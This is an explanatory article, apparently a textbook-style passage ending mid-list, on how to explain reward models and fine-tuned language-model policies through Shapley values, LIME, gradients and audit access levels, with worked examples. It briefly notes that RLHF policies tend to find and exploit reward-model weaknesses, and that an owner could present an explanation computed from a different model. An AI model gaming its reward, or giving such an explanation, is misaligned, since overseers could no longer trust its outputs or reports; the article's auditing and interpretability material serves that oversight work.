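# Explaining reward models and fine-tuned policies without disclosing their weights

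## Reward models, policies and the two kinds of explanation

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training with a narrower aim, usually to make its responses more useful and less harmful. In one common form of fine-tuning, a second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, and the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model being adjusted is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a policy as a map from each state to an action,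 or to a probability for each possible action. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

The behaviour of reward models and policies depends on their weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Companies often keep the weights secret because anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model. People outside the company still have reasons to ask why a reward model scored one answer above another, or why a policy refused a request. Lenders that use credit-scoring models face similar questions and commonly answer them in two ways. A feature ranking orders the features by how much they matter across all applicants. Per-input contributions give the number of points each feature added to or subtracted from one applicant's score. Both kinds of explanation can also be applied to reward models and policies, but the meaning of a reward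 score depends on how the model learned to produce it, so this section describes training first.

### Training a reward model on pairs

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Models were asked who the South African president is. One wrote only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the reader to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is more accurate, longer and more cautious, but the label used to train a reward model records only which answer was chosen. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs could learn to reward accuracy, length or caution, and an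 explanation of the model needs to show which.

To turn choices into scores, developers assume that the probability of a preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward model's score. Score gaps of 0, 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.95. Training adjusts the weights to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. A pair ranked wrongly by 3 points adds 3.05 to the sum, compared with 0.05 for a pair ranked correctly by 3 points, so most of the learning comes from wrongly ranked pairs.

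A reward model is usually a converted language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next token and attach a "scalar head", which multiplies each number in the model's internal summary of the text by a learned weight and adds up the products. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the summary usually comes from the final token. In LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model, it contains 4,096 numbers. The last step of a reward model is therefore a linear scorecard with unnamed features.

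The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The added amount can differ between prompts, because it cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. It is therefore better to ask why one response scored 1.5 more than another, which has a definite answer, than to ask why a response scored 4.2.

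The formula also assumes that one score can represent everyone's preferences. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption because annotators' preferences differ. An explanation can at best recover what the network learned from their pooled choices, which may include mistakes such as preferring confident wrong answers.

### Fine-tuning a policy against the score

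With the reward model in hand, developers let the policy write responses to many prompts, score the responses, and change the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unchecked, this process tends to find weaknesses in the reward model and exploit them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before this round of fine-tuning. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the policy π should maximise

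average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and τ sets the price of moving. The exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Take two responses to the same prompt that the reference model would write equally often, one of which scores a point higher. At τ = 1 the higher-scoring response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at τ = 0.5 about 7.4 times. Real training only approximates this solution, commonly with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits the size of each update.

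Explaining the reward model is not enough to explain the policy, because the policy's behaviour also depends on the reference model and on chance effects of optimisation. Some pipelines have no separate reward model to explain. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, trains the policy on the preference pairs in one stage.

There is also more to explain about a policy. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, sorts explanations by whether they cover the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action in a given situation. A feature ranking falls in the first category and per-input contributions in the third.

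### The two explanations on a scorecard

A credit scorecard is a weighted sum of an applicant's features. Suppose that one has two features: income in thousands, with a weight of 0.5, and missed payments, with a weight of −8. The mean income among applicants is 40 and the mean number of missed payments is 0.5. An applicant with an income of 30 and 2 missed payments applies for a loan. Each feature's contribution is its weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the mean:

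- income: 0.5 × (30 − 40) = −5
- missed payments: −8 × (2 − 0.5) = −12

The applicant scores 17 points below the average applicant, and the two contributions account for all 17. Missed payments rank first for this person. (The same arithmetic run backwards gives away the weight to anyone who knows the value and the mean.)

For a feature ranking, the lender repeats the calculation for every applicant and averages the sizes of the contributions without their signs. The signs have to go because signed contributions, measured from the mean, always average to zero. Suppose that the whole population consists of four people:

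| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | −5 | −12 |
| B | 80 | 0 | +20 | +4 |
| C | 20 | 0 | −10 | +4 |
| D | 30 | 0 | −5 | +4 |
| Mean absolute contribution | | | 10 | 6 |

Income ranks first overall, but applicant A scored low mainly because of missed payments, so a lender who answered A's complaint with the overall ranking would give the wrong reason. The ranking also depends on who is in the population. If all four applicants had the same income, income would rank last with a score of zero, whatever its weight.

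### Shapley values

In a scorecard each feature's effect is the same whatever the other features are. In a neural network it is not, and the explainer needs a rule for dividing up joint effects. The most studied rule comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share a payoff among players. Let N be the set of d features and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in a subset S are present, measured from its output when none are. The Shapley value of feature i is

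φᵢ = sum over all S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the features in S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all d features arrive in random order. The Shapley value is thus the average change that a feature makes over all orders of arrival. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the four axioms that single it out:

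- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole output, v(N).
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in every subset receive equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output receives zero.
- Linearity: the contributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate contributions.

No other rule satisfies all four.

In their smallest example, a model multiplies two features, f = x₁ × x₂, and both equal 1. If absent features are set to 0, whichever feature is added first changes nothing, and whichever is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each receives a contribution of ½. If "absent" instead means 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, adding x₁ changes nothing, so x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 1. Only the baseline, the starting point for the comparison, has changed, so a contribution published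 without its baseline is incomplete.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) noted in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value reduces to weight × (value − mean), which is the scorecard calculation. For other models, computing the exact value with d features takes 2^d evaluations, or about a million at 20 features. Sarpong and Commey treat anything beyond 20 features as generally infeasible. Explainers then sample random feature orders and average over them, or use Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP, which recovers Shapley values from a weighted regression. Both methods need only the model's outputs.

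For a reward model, the "players" can be the parts of a response, with v(S) computed from the response's score when only the parts in S remain. Each change in the formula is then a difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in the score cancels.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small scorecard to the model's behaviour around one input. For a text it works as follows:

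1. List the words of the text and mark each as present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make many copies with randomly chosen words removed.
3. Submit each copy z to the model and record the output f(z).
4. Give each copy a proximity weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g with at most K words that minimises the sum of proximity weight × (f(z) − g(z))².

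The coefficients of LIME's linear model are the contributions of each feature to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reward model could rely on the same kind of shortcut and still have high accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

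LIME and KernelSHAP both run a weighted regression on perturbed copies and differ mainly in the weights. LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that these weights do not in general recover Shapley values, so LIME's contributions need not add up to the output. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to copies with almost everything or almost nothing removed. An advantage of LIME is that its regression produces a measure of fit, so the explainer can see and report when g predicts the outputs on the perturbed copies badly.

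### Gradient-based attribution

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly. On the scorecard, the gradient is the list of weights, 0.5 and −8. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The explainer takes the gradient with respect to those numbers and adds up the results for each token.

The plain gradient, often called saliency, measures sensitivity. Multiplying it by the input gives a rough contribution, which is exact only if the model is linear. Elsewhere it can mislead, because a feature may have raised the output a great deal and then reached a plateau where the gradient is close to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy, Integrated Gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient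 along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)

The contributions then add up to f(x) − f(x′). Explainers approximate the average with about 20 to 300 steps, which takes far fewer model runs than Shapley values need for a long text. But someone has to compute derivatives through the network, and an ordinary query interface does not return them.

With the mean applicant as the baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give −5 and −12 on the scorecard. LIME gives the same values if its regression has an intercept and no cap on the number of features. The methods no longer agree when the model is nonlinear. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

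### Levels of access

What an explainer can compute depends on what the explainer can read.

| Access | Reward model | Policy | Explanations it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores or text | The score of any prompt and response | The text it writes | Shapley sampling, KernelSHAP and LIME on scores; for a policy, only how often it writes something over repeated samples |
| Token probabilities | Not applicable, as it writes no tokens | The probability of each possible next token | The same methods applied to the probability of one token; comparison with the reference model |
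| Gradients and activations | How the score responds to small changes; the values inside the network | The same, for each token's probability | Saliency, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients; methods that read or change internal values |
| Weights | Everything above, and a copy to keep | Everything above, and a copy to keep | All of the above, with unlimited retraining and alteration |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access to the weights strictly above access to token probabilities, since anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, and ranks both above plain queries. "Black-box" usually means queries only and "white-box" means full access, but the meaning of "grey-box" varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses it for access to token probabilities and some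 activations, and classes gradients as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs and settings of a deployed system, without any view of the model's internals. A report that describes access as "grey-box" should therefore specify what the explainer could read.

An auditor can be given access to a model's gradients and activations, not just query it, while its weights stay secret. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters, which stay on the owner's machines.

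The owner can also compute the explanation alone and disclose only the result. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which a customer submits an input to a bank, and the bank returns a prediction and an explanation but never the model. The bank can use any method in the table, but the customer has to trust the result. The bank has a motive to give an explanation that nobody can contest, and it could compute the explanation from a different model than the one that made the decision. An outsider who queries the model chooses the inputs and runs the method personally, so the bank can't select a convenient explanation. This requires less trust but rules out methods that need gradients or activations, which are among the strongest. The outsider also still has to assume that the model behind the interface is the one in use.

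### Why text is harder than a scorecard

Every applicant has an income, so a lender can average income's contribution to its model's output over all applicants. Responses don't share features in this way. The third word of one response has nothing to do with the third word of another, so ranking word positions would be meaningless. The explainer has to choose the features, which may be tokens, sentences, or attributes of the whole response such as its length or tone. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) listed 15 attributes for their study of reward models, including correctness, assertiveness and verbosity. Attributes recur across responses, so they can be ranked, but the ranking omits any attribute that isn't on the list.

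A second difficulty is how to remove a feature. The scorecard replaces an income with the mean income, but sentences have no mean. Deleting "not" from "do not mix bleach and ammonia" reverses the advice, and deleting "mix" leaves a broken sentence unlike any that may have appeared in the reward model's training data. The drop in score then reflects both the value of the word and the penalty for bad grammar. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues reject random replacement of words or tokens and require well-formed text. The usual baseline for Integrated Gradients on text, an embedding of all zeros, need not correspond to any real token.

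Words also depend on one another. Suppose a response names "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the explainer removes "Cyril". The surname still identifies him, so the score may barely change. The same could happen if the explainer removed the surname instead. Shapley values split the credit between the two words, but the size of each share depends on the definition of "absent". One definition replaces the missing word with text drawn independently of the remaining words, which produces names that belong to nobody. Another replaces it with text that usually accompanies the remaining words, which restores "Cyril". Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are.

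The number of word subsets to score grows exponentially with the length of a response. Responses in HelpSteer2, one of the preference datasets that Jiang and colleagues used, run to about 800 words, and the number of subsets of 800 words has 241 digits. Dividing such a response into 12 passages leaves 4,096 subsets, few enough for a reward model to score them all, but the explanation then cannot distinguish the effects of individual words within a passage.

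## Computing what each part of a response adds to its reward

To compute what each part of a response adds to its reward, an explainer must choose which quantity to explain, how to divide the response into parts, what to replace a removed part with, how to estimate the contributions, and how many queries to use. Any of these choices can change the published numbers, so the explainer should report all five. The explainer only needs to query the reward model for scores, although one way of removing parts also requires a language model to write replacement text.

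### The quantity

Preference pairs leave one amount per prompt undetermined in the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

for some function f of the prompt alone. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences, and they have the same optimal policy once developers add the KL penalty. More data would not settle which of them is the right one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its preferences contains enough information to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. Comparisons under a shared prompt can meet that standard and still reveal nothing about f.

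For the parts of a response, this does no harm. Hold the prompt x fixed and write y_S for the response with only the parts in S. Every term in the Shapley formula is a difference of the form

r′(x, y_(S with i)) − r′(x, y_S) = r(x, y_(S with i)) + f(x) − r(x, y_S) − f(x) = r(x, y_(S with i)) − r(x, y_S)

so all equivalent reward functions give the same contributions.

Now hold the response fixed and remove parts of the prompt instead, writing x_T for the prompt with only the parts in T:

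r′(x_(T with i), y) − r′(x_T, y) = r(x_(T with i), y) − r(x_T, y) + [f(x_(T with i)) − f(x_T)]

The bracketed term does not cancel, and because f can be any function, the contribution can take any value. Two reward models could agree on every comparison even if the second adds 10 points to any response when the prompt mentions a five-year-old. For the prompt "Explain tides to a five-year-old", an explainer who queries the second model will find that the phrase contributes 10 points more than it does in the first. The network does produce those points, but they don't come from annotators' choices and don't affect any ranking.

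Explaining the gap in reward between two responses, d(T) = r(x_T, y₁) − r(x_T, y₂), avoids this problem because both terms contain f(x_T), which cancels. The explanation then measures how much "to a five-year-old" favoured the first response over the second, and it is the same for all equivalent models. *PITA* (2025) uses the same kind of subtraction in a proof, where it subtracts the reward of the response a policy writes to the same prompt when it always picks the most probable token.

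For some reward models, prompt contributions are well defined without this step. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the two responses in a comparison need not share a prompt. If annotators also compare across prompts, the difference f(x₁) − f(x₂) enters the predicted probability, and with enough such comparisons only one constant for all prompts remains free. Some reward models for mathematics, such as those studied in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), estimate the probability that a solution is correct, which leaves no free term. Before publishing contributions for parts of a prompt, the explainer therefore needs to know how the owner trained the model.

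The contributions of response parts can explain either one response's score, measured from an empty response, or the difference in score between two real responses. A user who asks why answer 1 beat answer 2 wants the difference explained. It equals the sum of the contributions in answer 1 minus the sum in answer 2, provided that removing all the parts of either answer leaves the same empty text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that write text. It applies Integrated Gradients to the same model, prompt and generated text, and obtains a different map of important tokens for each question asked.

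### The parts

Tokens give the finest detail and need no judgement about where one part ends. But there are many of them, and a lone "of" or "-ing" has no meaning a reader could check. Sentences are few, most make sense without their neighbours, and software can reliably find their boundaries. However, a sentence can contain two things the reader wants to keep apart, such as a fact and a hedge. Claims, which are single statements that can be true or false, match the question people usually ask ("did the model reward the fact or the tone?"). But taking one claim out of a sentence means rewriting the sentence, and the new wording also affects the score.

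Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, a method that uses Shapley values during fine-tuning, divide a response into parts according to its length. Each part is a token in very short responses, a phrase from a grammatical parse in medium ones, and a whole sentence in long ones. When a response is a list of recommendations, each recommendation can be a part. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) computes Shapley values over such recommendations, whose order does not affect the reward.

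*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores within sentences and notes that methods based on perturbation can remove whole sentences directly. For rewards, removing whole sentences is better than combining token contributions. Averages don't add up to the total. For example, twenty tokens worth 0.1 each contribute 2 points, but their average is 0.1. Sums of token contributions do add up, but they can still differ from the contributions found by removing whole sentences, because the token calculation also involves scoring thousands of half-finished sentences.

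### Removing a part

Deletion removes part of the response and joins the text that remains. It is simple, needs one query per subset, and works well when the remaining text could pass for a response that someone wrote. But it also shortens the text, so if the reward model favors length, the deleted part's measured contribution will include some of the effect of length.

Masking replaces the removed text with neutral filler of the same length, so the other words stay in position. Cao and colleagues use empty spaces. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask symbol in its worked example. However, few responses in a preference dataset contain a row of blanks. A fully masked long response also differs from a fully masked short one, so the two may not share a baseline.

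Resampling uses a language model to fill the gap with new text several times, then averages the scores. Cao and colleagues call this the ideal definition, in which the parts in S stay fixed, the policy generates the rest, and the value is the expected reward. The baseline is then the average response that the policy would write, similar to the mean applicant in the credit scorecard. The resulting texts are natural, but ten rewrites per subset require ten times as many queries, the random rewrites add noise, and a model that sees the rest of the response may restore the removed content.

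Unnatural text matters because training doesn't determine its score. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on full responses may assign any value to the beginnings of responses, because the training loss contains no term for them. In their extreme case, the model gives a complete response its proper reward c and every unfinished one zero. The Shapley formula for a response with n parts then credits all of c to whichever part is added last. Each part comes last in 1/n of the orders, so each receives c/n. The explanation would credit every part equally regardless of its content, and the contributions would still sum to c.

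Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, since they generalize to similar texts. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) finds that ordinary reward models stay accurate on segments that are complete in meaning, which is a good reason to prefer sentences to tokens. Before relying on deletion, an explainer can also check how well the scores that the model being explained gives to partial responses correlate with its scores for the finished ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) computed this correlation using 50 random prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. If the correlation is low, deletion is measuring something other than quality.

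How a part of the input is removed can even reverse the conclusion about whether it matters. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured the absolute change in the scores of mathematical reward models when the input was altered. Deleting the whole question changed the score least, which suggests that the question barely matters. Deleting the second half of the solution often changed it more than deleting the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed it most. But replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores far more than deleting the question, especially on the school-level problems of GSM8K. Pairing the solution with a different question also had a larger effect than deleting the question.

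Xu and colleagues conclude that these models reward consistency and do little to check a solution against its question. A likely reason is that a worked solution repeats most of the question's numbers, so deleting the question removes little information, whereas new numbers create a contradiction. Anyone who reports that the question contributes almost nothing therefore has to specify that this was measured by deleting it.

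Even with careful rewriting, some of the score change after any edit comes from wording. *reWordBench* (2025) changes reward models' inputs in ways that should not affect the ranking, and a leading 27-billion-parameter model reversed its preference after a change of a few words. Scoring a few paraphrases of the same remainder shows how large the effect of wording is, and contributions smaller than that are not worth reporting.

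Every subset of the response should keep the end-of-text marker. Reward models usually compute their score at that last token, so leaving it out of some subsets can change the score enough to hide the effects of everything else.

### A worked example

Suppose that a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol and the response has three parts:

- A, a correct answer: "Ethanol boils at about 78 °C."
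- B, a disclaimer: "I am not a chemist, so please check this."
- C, a citation of a chemistry handbook.

The explainer deletes parts, queries the reward model on all eight subsets, and subtracts the score of the empty response. The results (invented for the example) are:

| Parts present | Reward above baseline |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 1 |
| A, C | 5 |
| B, C | 0 |
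| A, B, C | 4 |

Three parts can arrive in six orders. Each row below gives the change in reward as each part arrives:

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The averages add up to 4, the reward of the full response. The formula with subset weights gives the same averages. For C, it gives ⅓ × 0 (joining nothing) + ⅙ × 3 (joining A) + ⅙ × 0 (joining B) + ⅓ × 3 (joining A and B) = 1.5.

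The citation gets 1.5 points although it earns nothing alone. It is worth 3 points whenever the answer is already there and nothing otherwise, and the answer arrives before it in half of the orders. The figure of 1.5 never appears as an actual change in the reward. Similarly, the disclaimer costs a point if there is an answer to weaken and costs nothing if there isn't, which averages to −0.5. (How well these three values predict the rewards of the other subsets is a matter for the section on where additive explanations fail.)

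Simpler rules give different numbers. Removing one part at a time from the full response gives A 4, B −1 and C 3. These add up to 6 because the answer and the citation each get full credit for the reward they produce together. Scoring each part alone gives 2, 0 and 0. If a user wants to know how much reward the response would lose without the citation, the right answer is 3, not the citation's Shapley value.

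Under the Bradley-Terry model, reward differences are log-odds, so a gap of 4 points makes the odds of preferring the full response to the empty one e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Each part's contribution multiplies the odds by a factor: about 20 for the answer, 0.6 for the disclaimer and 4.5 for the citation.

### The estimator and the query budget

An exact calculation queries all 2ⁿ subsets of n parts, which for forty sentences means about 1.1 trillion queries.

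The simplest estimator draws m orders at random, adds the parts one at a time in each order, and averages each part's changes in reward. Each order takes n − 1 new queries, since all orders share the empty and full responses. The estimate is right on average, and its standard error is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of a part's change across orders. In the example, C's change is 3 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, so s is 1.5. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.15, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.29. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 takes about 860 orders, because halving the error requires four times as many orders.

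Whether 860 orders take fewer queries than an exact calculation depends on n. For a part with the same spread in a response of twelve parts, they would take about 9,500 queries, more than twice the 4,096 needed for an exact calculation. For a response of forty sentences, they would take about 34,000, while an exact calculation would be infeasible. It is sensible to run 20 or 30 orders first, compute s for each part, and then choose m to give the margin the reader needs. If the margins of several parts overlap, the explanation should not rank those parts.

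The changes in each order add up to the full reward, so the estimated contributions do too, even if the explainer draws only a few orders. A correct sum is therefore not evidence that the estimates are accurate.

Pairing each random order with its reverse often reduces the error substantially. In the example, the order A, B, C and its reverse C, B, A give changes for C of 3 and 0, which average to exactly 1.5. Each of the three such pairs gives exact values for all three parts, so two orders are enough. Pairing eliminates the error whenever parts interact only two at a time. When three or more parts interact together, some error can remain, though usually less than with independently drawn orders.

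Another option is to restrict the orders. Cao and colleagues arrange the parts in nested groups taken from a parse of the text. To compute a part's contribution, they try the combinations within its own group but switch every other group on or off as a block. The results are called Owen values, and the number of queries grows with the square of n. Cao and colleagues correctly call these values an approximation of Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues, who also use them, state that the two are provably equal. Suppose three parts earn 1 point only when all three are present. The Shapley values are ⅓ each. If the first two parts form a group, the third comes last in half of the permitted orders, and the Owen values are ¼, ¼ and ½. Because the grouping changes the explanation, it belongs in the report along with the baseline.

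LIME and KernelSHAP also depend on randomly altered copies of the text. The easiest way to check their results is to repeat the whole calculation with different random seeds and publish how much they vary.

### Contributions as training rewards

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the policy its reward at the end of the response, so the training algorithm has to determine which of several hundred tokens were responsible for it. In 2025, two groups tried to make this easier by dividing the reward among tokens or phrases, using explanations of the reward model to set each share. Their experiments are the largest practical use of reward contributions so far, but they do not necessarily test whether the contributions are correct.

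Koo and colleagues computed a SHAP or LIME score for every token, put the scores through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, and gave each token its share of the reward. They first mixed this with the ordinary end-of-response reward, using a fixed weight of 0.8 on the token scores. They then used Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate, to choose the weights over 25 short training runs. The policy and reward model had 7 billion and 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, and 3 billion and 1 billion on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences collected from AI models. For the win rates below, GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

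| How the reward was paid | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.64% |
| By the reward model's attention weights | 6.24 | 51.40% | 4.42 | 61.40% |
| By SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 53.95% | 4.46 | 53.81% |
| By LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.36% | 4.46 | 59.20% |
| By SHAP and LIME, searched weights | 6.58 | 56.28% | 4.51 | 64.82% |
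| By SHAP, LIME and attention, searched weights | 5.74 | 51.00% | 4.44 | 59.64% |

The best row has good results, but it is one of six searched combinations. SHAP alone did worse than the plain end reward on one of the two win rates. Adding attention to the best combination lowered all four figures, although the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues take this as a sign that 25 runs were too few for the search. They report a margin of about 4 points on one win rate, larger than several of the gaps in the table.

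The softmax also discards the signs of the contributions. In the ethanol example, it turns 3, −0.5 and 1.5 into 3.19, 0.10 and 0.71, so the disclaimer gets positive credit even though it lowered the reward. If the total reward were −4 instead, the part with the highest contribution would get the most negative value.

Cao and colleagues kept the signs of the Shapley values. In their illustration, a policy completes a film review that begins "While some scenes were", and the word "moving" gets +4.0 while the words of "disturbing to sit through" all get negative values. An earlier method based on attention weights can't produce negative values and gave much of the credit to the final full stop. They compared their method with training on the end reward and with a control that spread the reward evenly over all tokens, averaging five training runs for each. On film reviews, their method reached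 an average reward of 9.27, compared with 6.86 for the end reward and 7.73 for the even spread. The corresponding averages were 4.35, 1.60 and 1.68 on summaries of Reddit posts, and 7.31, 6.93 and 6.17 on user instructions. AI judges preferred the Shapley-trained policy's output to that of the end-reward policy in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions.

The even split serves as a control. On film reviews, it alone accounts for over a third of the improvement, so some of the benefit comes from giving reward earlier, regardless of which parts of the response receive it. On summaries it accounts for almost none, so the placement of the credit evidently helped there, which is mild evidence that the Shapley values were informative. Also on summaries, token-level values gave less reward per hour of computing than the attention method, while phrase-level values gave more.

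Both groups prove that dividing the reward in their way leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the parts for each response still add up to the same total and so the same response scores highest. But this holds for any split with the right total, including the even split and the softmax split that rewards the disclaimer. The proof therefore shows that the training objective is preserved, but not that the explanation is faithful.

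### SHAP and LIME on preference models

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used the two methods for their original purpose, to explain preferences. They tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs, and used AUC to measure how well each model separated preferred from rejected responses. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. From the text alone, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.74. They were then also given four numbers about every response: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how close it was in meaning to the prompt. With these, their scores rose to between 0.66 and 0.84.

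Oprea and Bâra show SHAP values for one pair of responses to a user who writes that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness when stressed, and the rejected one expresses happiness that the user enjoys drinking. The word "alcohol" has a SHAP value of +0.72 in the preferred response and +0.14 in the rejected one. They infer that the model responds to a word's context and not to the word itself. The values fit that inference, but they come from a single pair.

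The same example shows how much the scores depend on the method. "Deep" and "breaths" have identical SHAP values, as do "using" and "mindfulness", probably because the software scored each pair of neighbouring words as a block and split the credit evenly, as Owen values allow. In the rejected response, "drink" and "enjoying" have negative SHAP values but positive LIME weights, so a reader who saw only the SHAP values would draw the opposite conclusion about those words from one who saw only the LIME weights.

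Oprea and Bâra give only LIME weights for a second pair, in which both responses suggest cruel pranks. Every weight they list is negative, and the most negative, −0.0035 for "gullible", belongs to the response that annotators preferred. They interpret this as the model penalizing implicit harm less than open humiliation. That interpretation goes well beyond the evidence, because the weights are about 25 times smaller than the largest in the first example, and the most negative one counts against the preferred response.

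Their best-known finding is that single features have weak effects. Preferred responses average about 956 characters, only 16 more than rejected ones. Refusals make up 72 to 73% of both groups. The correlation with annotators' choices is 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness. These figures describe the dataset, since they come from comparing the responses annotators chose with those they rejected, not from SHAP or LIME calculations on a reward model. A reward model could still depend heavily on length, and testing for that requires the attribute-level methods of the next section.

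Oprea and Bâra argue that features which are weak alone become useful in combination. The citation in the ethanol example behaves this way, so the idea is sound, but their results support only part of it. Adding one feature at a time to the text raises the best model's AUC by 0.03 for length, 0.06 for toxicity, 0.02 for refusal and 0.05 for similarity. Toxicity brings the largest gain even though its scores are close to zero for most responses in both groups, so it may well help the model interpret the text. But the four gains add up to 0.16, while adding all four features together raises AUC by only 0.10. Gains in AUC need not add, because AUC has a ceiling, but a shortfall of that size suggests that the features mostly contain overlapping information. If they had strengthened one another, the joint gain should have been larger than the sum.

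## Ranking the attributes a reward model favours

To find out whether a reward model trained on HH-RLHF favours length, an explainer can make responses longer and see what happens to their scores. The same test works for confidence, agreement with the user, or any other attribute that a rewriter can change, and it needs only query access to the reward model. A ranking takes five steps:

1. Describe the attribute in words, such as "agrees with the opinion the user has stated".
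2. Draw a sample of prompts and responses, and have a language model write one version of each response with the attribute and one without it, changing as little else as possible.
3. Query the reward model for both scores, and subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it.
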